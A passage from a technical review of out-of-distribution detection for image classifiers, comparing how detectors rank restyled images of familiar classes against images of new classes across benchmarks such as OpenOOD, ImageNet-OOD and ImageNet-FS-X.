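Building these benchmarks still requires deciding how broad each label is. For the ImageNet part of OBJECTS, Yang and colleagues matched every CIFAR-10 class to several ImageNet classes by hand, and their "dogs" include the African hunting dog, a wild species separate from the domestic dog.

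The most striking result was on DIGITS. With MNIST as the only familiar data, the energy score separated notMNIST letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.67%. When USPS and SVHN digits also counted as familiar, the AUROC for the same letters fell to 25.49%, far below the 50% expected by chance.

These two figures reveal how the detector treated the restyled digits. AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC for a mixed familiar set is the average over its groups, weighted by their size. The mixture contains 10,000 MNIST digits and 35,330 restyled ones. If the same network produced both results, the AUROC $A$ for restyled digits alone satisfies

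$$25.49 = \frac{10{,}000 \times 99.67 + 35{,}330 \times A}{45{,}330}$$

which gives $A \approx 4.5\%$. In more than 95% of pairs, the energy score ranked a restyled digit as stranger than a letter.

At a threshold that accepts 95% of MNIST digits, the detector that looked nearly perfect on the old test would refuse at least 95% of the restyled digits from the two other sources. It refused 98% of the letters at that threshold, so any restyled digit it accepted would rank as more familiar than all of those letters. Restyled digits rank as more familiar than letters in at most 4.5% of digit-letter pairs, so the detector could accept no more than about 5% of the restyled digits.

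Yang and colleagues then checked whether a detector could pass the old test using style alone. For each channel $c$ of the network's first layer, which responds to simple patterns such as edges, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the values $z$ over all $H \times W$ positions in the image:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left(z_{c,h,w}-\mu_c\right)^2}$$

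These numbers reflect properties such as brightness, contrast and stroke thickness, but they discard the positions of the strokes, which distinguish a 3 from a B. A simple probability model of these statistics achieved an AUROC of 99.79% on notMNIST and 99.94% on FashionMNIST, better than the energy score on both. (The paper prints their average as 99.78%, which must be a slip because it is lower than both figures.) A detector could therefore pass the old test with almost no information about which symbol an image showed. This doesn't prove that the energy score relied on style, but such reliance would explain its collapse on restyled digits.

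Softmax confidence did little better than energy on the full-spectrum version, with 32.54% on notMNIST. The Mahalanobis score still achieved 79.10%, although Yang and colleagues had tuned it with 1,000 notMNIST images. Their own score, SEM, is designed to cancel out style and reached 96.74%.

DIGITS is an extreme case, because training a very small network only on white digits against a black background does not teach it to ignore colour or clutter. Scores fell less on OBJECTS, where average near-OOD AUROCs were 71.55% for softmax confidence, 65.91% for energy and 72.50% for Mahalanobis. Yang and colleagues suggest that more complex pictures lead a network to learn more about meaning.

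On COVID, softmax confidence ranked a CT scan as stranger than a familiar chest X-ray only 11% of the time. This benchmark is the closest of the three to real use but the hardest to interpret. Its restyled group has only 375 X-rays, all from Covid patients, whereas about half the training X-rays show no Covid, so the hospital and the mix of diagnoses change together. The CT scans are also a doubtful example of a new class, because the system's task is to identify Covid, and a CT scan of a Covid patient shows the same disease through a different machine. A network trained on X-rays probably can't read CT scans, which is a good reason to refuse them, but that reason concerns reliability rather than class.

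### Results on ImageNet

OpenOOD v1.5, from Zhang and colleagues, applies the same design to ImageNet. The ordinary version of the test compares 45,000 ImageNet photographs with two near-OOD sets: SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The full-spectrum version keeps the new classes and adds 50,000 familiar images from three collections:

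- ImageNet-C, photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity (10,000 images)
- ImageNet-R, pictures of 200 of the classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons (30,000 images)
- ImageNet-V2, new photographs that its makers collected in imitation of the original test set (10,000 images)

Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. Detection by maximum softmax probability fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, while MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, fell only from 72.85% to 66.17%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives full-spectrum results for about 20 detectors on each new-class set. These figures make the weighted-average calculation from DIGITS possible for ImageNet too. The last column of the table shows how well each detector must have ranked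 new classes above the restyled images alone.

| Detector | Ordinary test, near-OOD AUROC (%) | Full-spectrum test (%) | Restyled images alone, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 57.5 | 40 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.6 | 39 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 46.0 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 51.8 | 34 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 60.5 | 45 |
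| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

ASH removes the weaker features of an image and amplifies the rest before computing the energy. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient, a measure of how much the network's weights would have to change to make its prediction uniform.

All five standard scores and ASH fall below 50% in the last column. Given a restyled image of a taught class and an image of a new class, they more often rank the restyled one as stranger. The order of the detectors also changes, with MOS moving from three points behind softmax confidence on the ordinary test to five points ahead on the full-spectrum test.

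The size of the fall depends partly on the share of restyled images in the benchmark. OpenOOD also has a smaller benchmark with only the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. It keeps all 30,000 ImageNet-R pictures but only about a fifth of the other familiar images, so restyled images make up about four fifths of the familiar set, compared with about half in the full ImageNet test. On the smaller benchmark, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell 29 points, from 83.3% to 54.4%, almost twice its loss on the full test. The AUROC for restyled images alone is about 47% in both tests, so their larger share can account for most of the extra loss.

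A better network helps to some extent. Zhang and colleagues compared three networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and two, DINOv2 and CLIP, pretrained on much larger collections. DINOv2 beat the ImageNet network in every test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, was clearly better than the ImageNet network on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

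Newer detectors still do much worse when restyled images count as familiar. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) makes tiny changes to an image and measures how much its strongest features shift, because new classes tend to produce less stable features. Averaged over eight networks, one version of the method had a near-OOD AUROC of 80.50% on the ordinary test, 6.6 points ahead of the best rival. Regmi's full-spectrum test, which counts restyled images as familiar, also includes ImageNet-ES, photographs taken under varied lighting and camera settings. On that test the same version scored 55.03%, and its lead shrank to 1.7 points.

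Guglielmo and Masana's method replaces an image's feature values with those of a typical familiar image while keeping their rank order. It averaged 70.25% over the five new-class sets in the full-spectrum ImageNet test. ASH had the highest average, 76.25%, because it did well on the easier sets. It scored 89.53% on textures but only 54.66% on SSB-hard, where no detector exceeded 61.33% and the nearest-neighbour detector scored 43.78%.

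### Whether these refusals are false alarms

The classifier also does badly on the added restyled images. Its accuracy is 76.18% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 54.35% on the whole familiar set, in which 50,000 of the 95,000 images are restyled. This implies that it labels only about 35% of the restyled images correctly.

This makes "false alarm" ambiguous. Suppose a detector refuses every restyled image and nothing else. If the goal is new-class detection, all 50,000 refusals are false alarms, because every image shows a taught class. If the goal is failure detection, only about 17,400 are false alarms, because the classifier would have mislabelled the other 32,600 or so images.

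Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for counting all 50,000 as errors. The first is that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new. This is a good reason if the flag is meant to identify new classes, for example so that a developer can add them. It matters less if the flag only sends the image to a person. The second is that refusals waste the classifier's ability to cope with restyled images. This applies to the 35% that the classifier gets right, but refusing the other 65% prevents wrong answers.

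The low accuracy does not show that the detectors refuse the right images, though. An AUROC for new classes does not measure whether the restyled images with high strangeness scores are the ones the classifier gets wrong. Two detectors could refuse the same number of drawings and get the same result on this benchmark, even if one refused mostly drawings the classifier got wrong and the other refused mostly drawings it got right.

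### New classes in the same styles

In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, the added drawings and corrupted photographs all show taught classes. Style is therefore still a partial clue to the right answer, but an unfamiliar style now suggests accepting an image, where in the old tests it suggested rejecting it. A detector that accepted every drawing would gain points without recognising what any of them showed.

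*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) removes image style as a clue to whether a class is new. Its first test, ImageNet-X, divides ImageNet's thousand classes into 500 familiar and 500 new ones, splitting up close relatives so that, for instance, dalmatians are familiar and Great Pyrenees are new. Its second, ImageNet-FS-X, adds ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, divided by class in the same way, so that familiar and new classes both appear as ordinary photographs, drawings and corrupted photographs in similar proportions.

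A detector that responded only to style would score about 50% on ImageNet-FS-X. It would correctly rank a drawing of a new class as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a familiar one, but about equally often it would wrongly rank a drawing of a familiar class as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new one.

Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP, and all of them scored lower on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of what each familiar class is not, did best on both tests, scoring 80.95% on ImageNet-X and 75.14% on ImageNet-FS-X. The ranking of the detectors hardly changed between the two tests (rank correlation 0.90).

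These losses are much smaller than those on OpenOOD, but this doesn't show that CLIP tolerates style better. The new classes are restyled too, so a detector that reacts to style gets some rankings right and others wrong, and these partly cancel in the total. Noda and colleagues also report that detectors fitted to a few example images of the familiar classes lost more on average than those that needed no such images. The difference is small (5.9 points against 5.3), and CLIPN-A, which needed no example images, had the largest single loss.

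Their third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses changes that occur naturally. One part contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its new classes are other animal species and empty scenes, and its restyled familiar images come from cameras in other places. The other part contains satellite images. Its new classes are other types of building or land use, and its restyled familiar images come from different years. All nine detectors scored between 51% and 57% on the satellite images. They scored between 58% and 79% on the wildlife photographs, where NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-FS-X, came last.

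Covariate shift is probably not the main cause of these poor results. CoOp, one of the detectors fitted to example images, classified 40.8% of familiar animals correctly at the old camera sites and 41.4% at the new ones. It struggled to tell the species apart even where the cameras had not changed, so its trouble recognising a species as new is unsurprising.

### What a pooled AUROC leaves out

Very different detectors can have the same AUROC on a mixed familiar set. If the set is half photographs and half drawings, a detector that ranks new classes above photographs 60% of the time and above drawings 60% of the time has a pooled AUROC of 60%. So does one that ranks them above photographs 100% of the time and above drawings 20% of the time. The second detector is perfect for a user whose familiar inputs are all photographs, but worse than guessing for a user whose familiar inputs are all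 drawings.

The calculations above separate ordinary from restyled images but can't show how results differ among the restyled groups. ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs, so detectors probably treat it much like the original test set. If so, the results for drawings and corrupted photographs must be even worse than the table suggests.

AUROC also doesn't give the refusal rate at a threshold a developer might use. Guglielmo and Masana report FPR95 as well, with OOD inputs as the positives. To catch 95% of the SSB-hard images, softmax confidence has to flag 84% of the familiar set, and the nearest-neighbour score has to flag 91%. No one would run a system that way, and a developer would more likely choose a threshold that refuses, say, 5% of ordinary familiar images. The developer would then want to know what share of drawings, blurred photographs and images of new classes the system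 refuses at that threshold. Neither AUROC nor the pooled FPR95 gives those shares.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating restyled familiar images, near-OOD images and far-OOD images separately. They built three benchmarks from medical images and tested how well 24 detectors distinguish each group from ordinary images. They point out that hospitals often lack the data to train a model that works with every scanner, so detecting a change of scanner can be as useful as tolerating it.

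The version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers of the network had the best average on medical near-OOD images, at 96%, but its near-OOD AUROC on OpenOOD's ordinary ImageNet test was 49.67%, no better than chance. The separate figures explain this difference. In the medical benchmark that uses microscope images of tumour cells, the method detected a change of scanner with an AUROC of 99%. It was also nearly perfect on cells from another species that came from a different scanner and laboratory. It did much worse when the type of cell changed while the species, scanner and laboratory stayed the same. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds largely by detecting covariate shift, which it picks up from the early layers. A hospital might therefore choose this detector to refuse scans from unfamiliar machines, but should not rely on it to find unfamiliar diseases.

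Separate reporting still requires assigning each image to a group, and benchmarks do this differently. OpenOOD treats ImageNet-V2 as covariate-shifted ID, while a variant test in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) labels ImageNet-V2 pictures of taught classes "closed-set OOD". In a brain-scan benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, the classifier learns to recognise Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. They count CT scans of the same group of people as near-OOD because they expect the classifier to be unreliable on them, even though the labels "healthy" and "Alzheimer's" still apply. Their rule for such cases is therefore closer to failure detection than to new-class detection.

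## Controlled experiments that change the class and keep the appearance

Many of the new classes in full-spectrum benchmarks come from other image collections, so these benchmarks are not very informative about new classes whose pictures look just like the training photographs. Several research teams have built tests that change the class while keeping the appearance as constant as possible.

### Why new-class test sets also change the source

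Researchers who need unfamiliar pictures for an ImageNet classifier usually borrow another dataset, such as iNaturalist (wildlife and plants), SUN (scenes) or Textures. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD dataset, object that each of these covers a narrow domain. More varied, hand-picked sets such as NINCO and OpenImage-O still come from outside ImageNet and may differ from it in ways that nobody has checked. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a method for combining detectors, describes near-OOD sets as changing only the meaning and far-OOD sets as also changing the appearance a great deal. If Yang and colleagues are right, that description is too simple, because OpenOOD counts NINCO as near-OOD and NINCO may differ from ImageNet in more than meaning.

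The thousand classes that most classifiers learn, known as ImageNet-1K, are part of a collection of about 21,000 classes, ImageNet-21K. The same procedure produced both, so pictures from the remaining classes should look much like the training data while belonging to new classes. However, the labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and some of them overlap. One earlier test set drawn from ImageNet-21K has "pastry dough" as a new class, although "dough" is already a training class. Another has "basin", whose pictures often look just like those of the training class "lakeside". It is sensible for a detector to accept such pictures, but the benchmark counts this as a miss.

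### How ImageNet-OOD keeps the source constant

Yang and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K and removed doubtful classes in several steps:

1. They removed the taught classes along with every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes the taught class "ice cream".
2. They removed everything under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a taught class, but WordNet doesn't link the two.
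3. They redefined each taught class as broadly as the other taught classes allowed and removed whatever fell inside the broader class. This deals with cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.
4. They compared the remaining candidates with the taught classes by eye. "Viola" is too close to "violin", and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a taught class.

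Comparing all 5,074 remaining candidates with a thousand taught classes would have meant checking about five million pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore compared only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent in WordNet. The sisters of "microwave" include "oven" and "coffee maker". This left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours selecting classes and another six reviewing images, and ended with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

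The final list is mostly tools, household objects, dishes and fruit, with no animals, so ImageNet-OOD can't be used to test whether a detector would flag a new dog breed. Yang and colleagues also inspected the thousand images that a standard network placed closest to ImageNet and removed those that looked indistinguishable from ImageNet classes. This may have made the test slightly easier, which would make low scores stronger evidence of a detector's weakness.

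### New classes and restyled pictures at the same distance

In the first experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors respond more strongly to a change of style than to an equally large change of class. To measure the size of a change, they used a separate network trained on unlabelled photographs from another collection, and computed the distance in its features from each test picture to the closest ImageNet picture. They then sorted ImageNet-OOD and the restyled pictures in ImageNet-R into 100 groups each by distance, and calculated how well each detector separated each group from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

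Detection improved with distance for both kinds of picture. But at similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all separated the restyled pictures better than the new classes. (ViM combines features with logits, and ReAct caps unusually large feature values before it computes a score.) Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset:

$$\text{AUROC} = \beta \cdot \text{distance} + \alpha$$

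For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD, a gap of almost ten percentage points. For maximum softmax probability, the two intervals overlapped.

This is good evidence that the newer scores favour style, but it depends on the network used to measure distance. "The same distance" refers to distance in that network's features, and a different network might measure a cartoon as a larger change. The comparison of $\alpha$ also describes the gap at distance zero, which holds at other distances only if the two lines have similar slopes.

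### A zoomed ostrich

Yang and colleagues also took one ImageNet photograph of an ostrich and zoomed in on it. Before the zoom, the classifier was almost 100% confident in the correct label, and all four detectors ranked the picture as more familiar than at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, the classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence, but the rankings changed:

| Detector | Share of new-class pictures that rank as stranger than the zoomed ostrich |
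|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

If a developer set each threshold to refuse 75% of the new-class pictures, softmax confidence and energy would still accept the zoomed ostrich, while ViM and ReAct would refuse it. This example shows that a detector's decision can change when neither the correct label nor the classifier's answer has changed, but a single picture cannot show how often this happens.

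### Networks that have learned nothing

In the next experiment, Yang and colleagues ran the usual detectors on five copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, with random weights. They reasoned that an untrained network has no familiar data, so every AUROC should be close to 50%.

ImageNet-OOD came out at about 50%, as expected. But the detectors rated heavily blurred photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as more familiar. They also tended to rate the pictures in ImageNet-R as more familiar than ordinary photographs. A second network design gave the same pattern, and so did a third for every detector except ViM.

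Some detectors need not score exactly 50% when the network's weights are random. ViM, for example, uses statistics of the features that the training photographs produce, so it still has familiar data to compare with. The experiment nevertheless shows that blur and noise can change the scores even when the network has learned nothing about what pictures show. It also serves as a check on ImageNet-OOD, because the random networks would probably have separated its pictures from ImageNet's too if the two sets had differed in sharpness or grain.

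The bias in untrained networks can't fully explain how trained ones behave. Untrained networks tended to rank ImageNet-R as familiar, but detectors on trained networks rank it as strange. Training must therefore add its own sensitivity to style, or at least reverse the existing one.

### Results across 13 networks

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The first three columns give each detector's average AUROC, in per cent, for ranking new classes as stranger than restyled pictures of the classes the networks were trained on. The last two columns give the average AUROC for ranking new classes as stranger than ordinary photographs.

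| Detector | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R | ImageNet-OOD against sketches | ImageNet-OOD against corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | ImageNet-OOD against ordinary photographs | OpenImage-O against ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.0 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Maximum logit | 40.4 | 41.0 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 38.9 | 39.9 | 51.5 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
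| Mahalanobis | 37.8 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| ViM | 35.9 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 36.9 | 26.3 | 39.7 | 59.3 | 76.0 |
| Max-Cosine | 36.3 | 38.0 | 55.4 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| ASH | 46.2 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| ReAct | 35.0 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 82.7 |

Every detector falls below 50% on ImageNet-R and on sketches. ViM's 35.9% means that it ranks a random restyled picture as stranger than a random new-class picture about 64 times in 100. Suppose we move the threshold so that the share of restyled pictures refused rises in even steps from none to all. Averaged over those steps, ViM wrongly refuses half of the restyled pictures, which show familiar classes, and catches only 36% of the new-class ones.

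Reversing the detector doesn't help. ViM ranks new classes as stranger than ordinary photographs about 80% of the time, so a reversed version would refuse ordinary photographs first. New classes tend to score between ordinary photographs and restyled ones, so a single threshold can't separate them from both.

Some of these refusals might be useful if the classifier would have mislabelled the restyled pictures anyway, so Yang and colleagues also counted how many correctly classified pictures each detector would refuse at the threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD. Softmax confidence refused 18% of correctly classified ordinary photographs, 42% of correctly classified ImageNet-R pictures and 54% of correctly classified corrupted photographs. ViM refused 22%, 69% and 85%, which means it refused a larger share of correctly classified corrupted photographs than of pictures from new classes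 (75%). The nearest-neighbour score refused 58%, 83% and 92%.

The last two columns of the table show how newer detectors compare with softmax confidence. On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit beats it by 3.3 points, ViM by 4.3 and ASH by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit leads by 0.7 points, ViM is level and ASH is slightly behind. Max-Cosine, a variant of the maximum logit that ignores the length of the feature vector, has the largest lead there, 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues found similar results for detectors from the open-set recognition literature and for one that uses gradients. On a single ResNet-50, for example, OpenMax was 3.4 points ahead of softmax confidence on OpenImage-O and 1.0 ahead on ImageNet-OOD, while GradNorm was behind on both.

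To find out why the gains disappear, Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the detectors disagreed most. ViM tended to give high strangeness scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH to pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O seems to have more such pictures than ImageNet-OOD, which supports the view that the newer detectors had been gaining points from the change of source. But the two datasets also contain different classes, and those in ImageNet-OOD are closely related to the taught ones, so part of the loss may come from harder classes. The comparison doesn't separate these effects.

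### Class and style as separate axes

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also separates the two shifts, but it counts detecting either one as a success. Its example is a car's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. The system needs one warning for a bicycle, which is an unknown concept, and another at night, when the objects are familiar but its performance is likely to drop.

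They describe a picture by its attributes. Semantic attributes $Y_S$, such as the shape of a bird's beak, determine the label. Covariate attributes $Y_C$, such as the background, can vary freely without changing it. The two shifts are then

$$p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$$

The attribute definition is clearer than the paper's other definition because it allows either shift to occur without the other. The other definition requires semantic shift to leave $P(X)$ unchanged, which is hardly possible when new objects appear. But the attribute definition still counts it as semantic shift when only the proportions of cats and dogs change.

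Wang and colleagues used the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) for the semantic axis. Its ImageNet part consists of new classes from ImageNet-21K, graded "easy" or "hard". Its bird part, CUB-SSB, has 200 species split into seen and unseen, with the unseen species graded by how closely their visible attributes match those of the seen ones. For the covariate axis, they used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. They also report Waterbirds results as "easy" and "hard", but they define those grades only for unseen species, so it is unclear whether this test changes only the background.

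These are some of their AUROCs (in per cent) for a ResNet-50, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the familiar data:

| Test pictures | Shift | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | covariate | 64.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet-R | covariate | 80.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet-SSB, easy | semantic | 80.2 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-SSB, hard | semantic | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 |

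Wang and colleagues conclude that the maximum logit and energy are the most reliable scores, because both respond to the magnitude of the features, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar pictures. This is reasonable for their goal, but the table shows that replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit adds six points on ImageNet-R and only about a tenth of a point on new classes. This closely matches the ImageNet-OOD result, even though a different team chose the classes. The newer scores therefore help a developer who wants a warning when appearance changes, such as at nightfall, but offer almost no benefit for detecting only new classes.

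The table also shows that detectors do not always respond more to style than to class. They detect the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R more easily than either group of new classes, but the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C less easily, so the strength of the change in style matters.

Wang and colleagues also examined where in a network each shift appears. They trained a small network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation at each of its four stages. On the other six CIFAR-10 classes, the early stages responded much as they did to familiar pictures, and differences appeared only later. Photographs of house numbers, which come from another source, produced very different activations early on and more familiar-looking ones towards the end. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so this pattern is expected if a new source changes the surface appearance of images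 and a new class from the same source doesn't.

They also tested outlier exposure, which adds unrelated pictures to the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 300,000 random images as outliers, it raised the maximum logit's average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% across six test sets from other sources. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it lowered average AUROC across the semantic tests from 84.1% with ordinary training to 80.8% with photographs of places as outliers and 71.1% with a large general collection. Performance fell as the training outliers got further from the test pictures. The near-perfect results on small benchmarks therefore seem to have depended on training outliers that happened to resemble the test data.

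Wang and colleagues propose *outlier-aware accuracy*, which counts it as correct to accept a picture that the classifier labels correctly or to refuse one that it would mislabel. Averaged over thresholds, the scores were 0.661 for softmax confidence, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy. This order is the reverse of the one on ImageNet-R, though the differences are tiny.

### Grading both shifts

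The experiments so far treat each class as either taught or new. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this division to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains can be removed from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. "African bush elephant" is technically a different label from "African elephant", and a photograph labelled "athlete" may show someone in a T-shirt, when "T-shirt" is a taught class. They therefore grade how far each picture is from the training data in meaning and in appearance.

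They do this with CLIP, which places pictures and texts in a shared feature space. A matrix $W$ rotates each CLIP feature vector $f$, of length $l$, and the result is cut in half:

$$f_{\text{sem}} = (fW)_{1 \dots l/2}, \qquad f_{\text{cov}} = (fW)_{l/2+1 \dots l}$$

Long and colleagues learned $W$ from short texts, because it is easy to change one part of a text and keep the rest. They paired each text with one that named a different object in the same style and one that named the same object in a different style. Training pushed differences in object into the first half and differences in style into the second. They then applied $W$ to pictures. A picture's semantic grade depends on the distance from its $f_{\text{sem}}$ to those of nearby ImageNet-1K pictures, and its covariate grade depends on the same distance for $f_{\text{cov}}$. They divided ImageNet-21K into 64 groups, using eight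 grades of each kind.

The separation works fairly well. CLIP classified ImageNet pictures with 67.5% accuracy using the semantic half alone, against 70.1% with the full features. The covariate half alone gave 7.3%, which is low but above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes, so the half that is supposed to describe style still contains some information about the class.

Long and colleagues then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50, treating each group in turn as the OOD data. From the lowest semantic grade to the highest, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points for most detectors. GradNorm and another method, RankFeat, barely improved. Style had a smaller effect, and for almost every detector AUROC fell as the style grade rose. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, for each step up in grade. The last two columns are for synthetic pictures.

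| Detector | Meaning, ImageNet-21K | Style, ImageNet-21K | Meaning, synthetic | Style, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

Since every picture in this test counts as OOD, a lower AUROC means the detector ranked the pictures as more familiar. This seems to contradict ImageNet-OOD, where unusual styles looked strange. Long and colleagues suggest that styles in ImageNet-21K hardly go beyond those in ImageNet-1K. They think such mild changes hide the new class by making it harder for the network to extract what a picture shows, without looking strange themselves.

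To test stronger changes, they used an image generator to produce 5,000 pictures for each of 64 combinations of grades, in 51 styles that included stained glass, pixel art and papercut. Many, but not all, detectors ranked these pictures as stranger when the style was further from the training data. For the Mahalanobis score, a step in style had slightly more effect than a step in meaning. The relation between style and strangeness therefore seems to change direction as the change in style grows, since a mild change can conceal a new class and a drastic one can trigger a refusal by itself.

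The synthetic set also corrects an imbalance in ImageNet-21K, where pictures far from the training data in meaning tend to be far from it in style too. The group with the lowest grade on both scales has 472,201 pictures, while the group with the highest semantic grade and the lowest covariate grade has 898. But a network can partly recognise generated pictures by traces that the generator leaves, and most detectors did better on these pictures even where the meaning had hardly changed.

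These results qualify the conclusion from ImageNet-OOD but don't overturn it. On real photographs with mild variations in style, meaning was the main influence on most detectors. However, a step in meaning isn't the same amount of change as a step in style, so the sizes of the two effects depend on how Long and colleagues divided the scales into steps. Their test also has no separate group of restyled pictures from taught classes, so it can't measure how often a detector would refuse a drawing of a dog.

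### Other class boundaries and larger models

The results of all these tests depend on how the classes were chosen. With a ResNet-50, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 79.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 75.0% on the hard part of ImageNet-SSB, although both take their new classes from ImageNet-21K. That four-point difference is larger than most differences between softmax confidence, the maximum logit and energy on either set. Another limitation is that the main experiments used image classifiers of modest size, nearly all convolutional. Larger networks pretrained on broader data might behave differently.

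Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD on transformers and on networks pretrained on internet-scale data. Besides the DINOv2 result described earlier, they tested a wider set of 54 models with nine designs and six kinds of pretraining. Larger models learned more features that separate the new classes from the training classes, but the number of these features grew very slowly with model size. Irrelevant features still accounted for much of the gap between the best practical score and the oracle, so new classes from the same source remain difficult for large models.

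CLIP-based detectors show the same dependence on the test set. Noda and colleagues also ran their nine detectors on conventional test sets from other sources. All nine scored between 90% and 95% on a mixture of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, but between 67% and 81% on ImageNet-X, their split of ImageNet's own classes. NegLabel, the best detector on the mixture, came eighth on ImageNet-X. Again, the conventional sets differ from ImageNet-X in both classes and source, but ImageNet-X includes animals, which ImageNet-OOD leaves out.

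*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that breaks a network's activations at several layers into simpler features and compares them with the typical pattern for the predicted class. On a vision transformer, the detector had an AUROC of 98.6% for handwritten digits and 96.4% for iNaturalist, but 72.6% for SSB-hard. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, it also accepted 84% of the SSB-hard ones. On a ResNet-50, it had a better average over eight test sets than the maximum logit (89.6% against 87.2%) but did much worse on SSB-hard (64.3% against 72.5%). A better average over test sets that mostly come from other sources can therefore hide worse performance on new classes from the same source.

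Their layer-by-layer analysis partly supports Wang and colleagues' account. Earlier layers were best for detecting Textures and corrupted photographs, and the final layer was best for detecting NINCO's new classes. But the final layer was also best for ImageNet-R, so a detector that ignored early layers would still respond to style.

Broad pretraining seems to help more with flagging new objects than with flagging changed conditions. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared networks of the same design with different pretraining. Networks trained only on ImageNet were competitive with more broadly trained models at flagging fog and rain in street scenes, but fell well behind them at flagging unfamiliar objects. The study counts flagging fog as a success, so it doesn't show whether the broadly trained models would tolerate fog if the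 task were to flag only new objects.

None of these studies repeats the direct comparison of ImageNet-R with ImageNet-OOD on a large pretrained model. Evidence is even scarcer for models that give text answers to questions about images. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, describes research on how they handle the two shifts as limited, and its tests cover only covariate shift.

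## Controlled experiments that keep the class and change the camera or add marks

A drawing of a dog differs from a photograph of one in many ways at once, and software generates the blur and noise in ImageNet-C. Baek, Park and colleagues (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024) wanted changes that arise in a real camera. They displayed pictures on a large television in a small dark room and photographed the screen repeatedly, changing only the room lights and the camera settings.

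### One picture under many exposures

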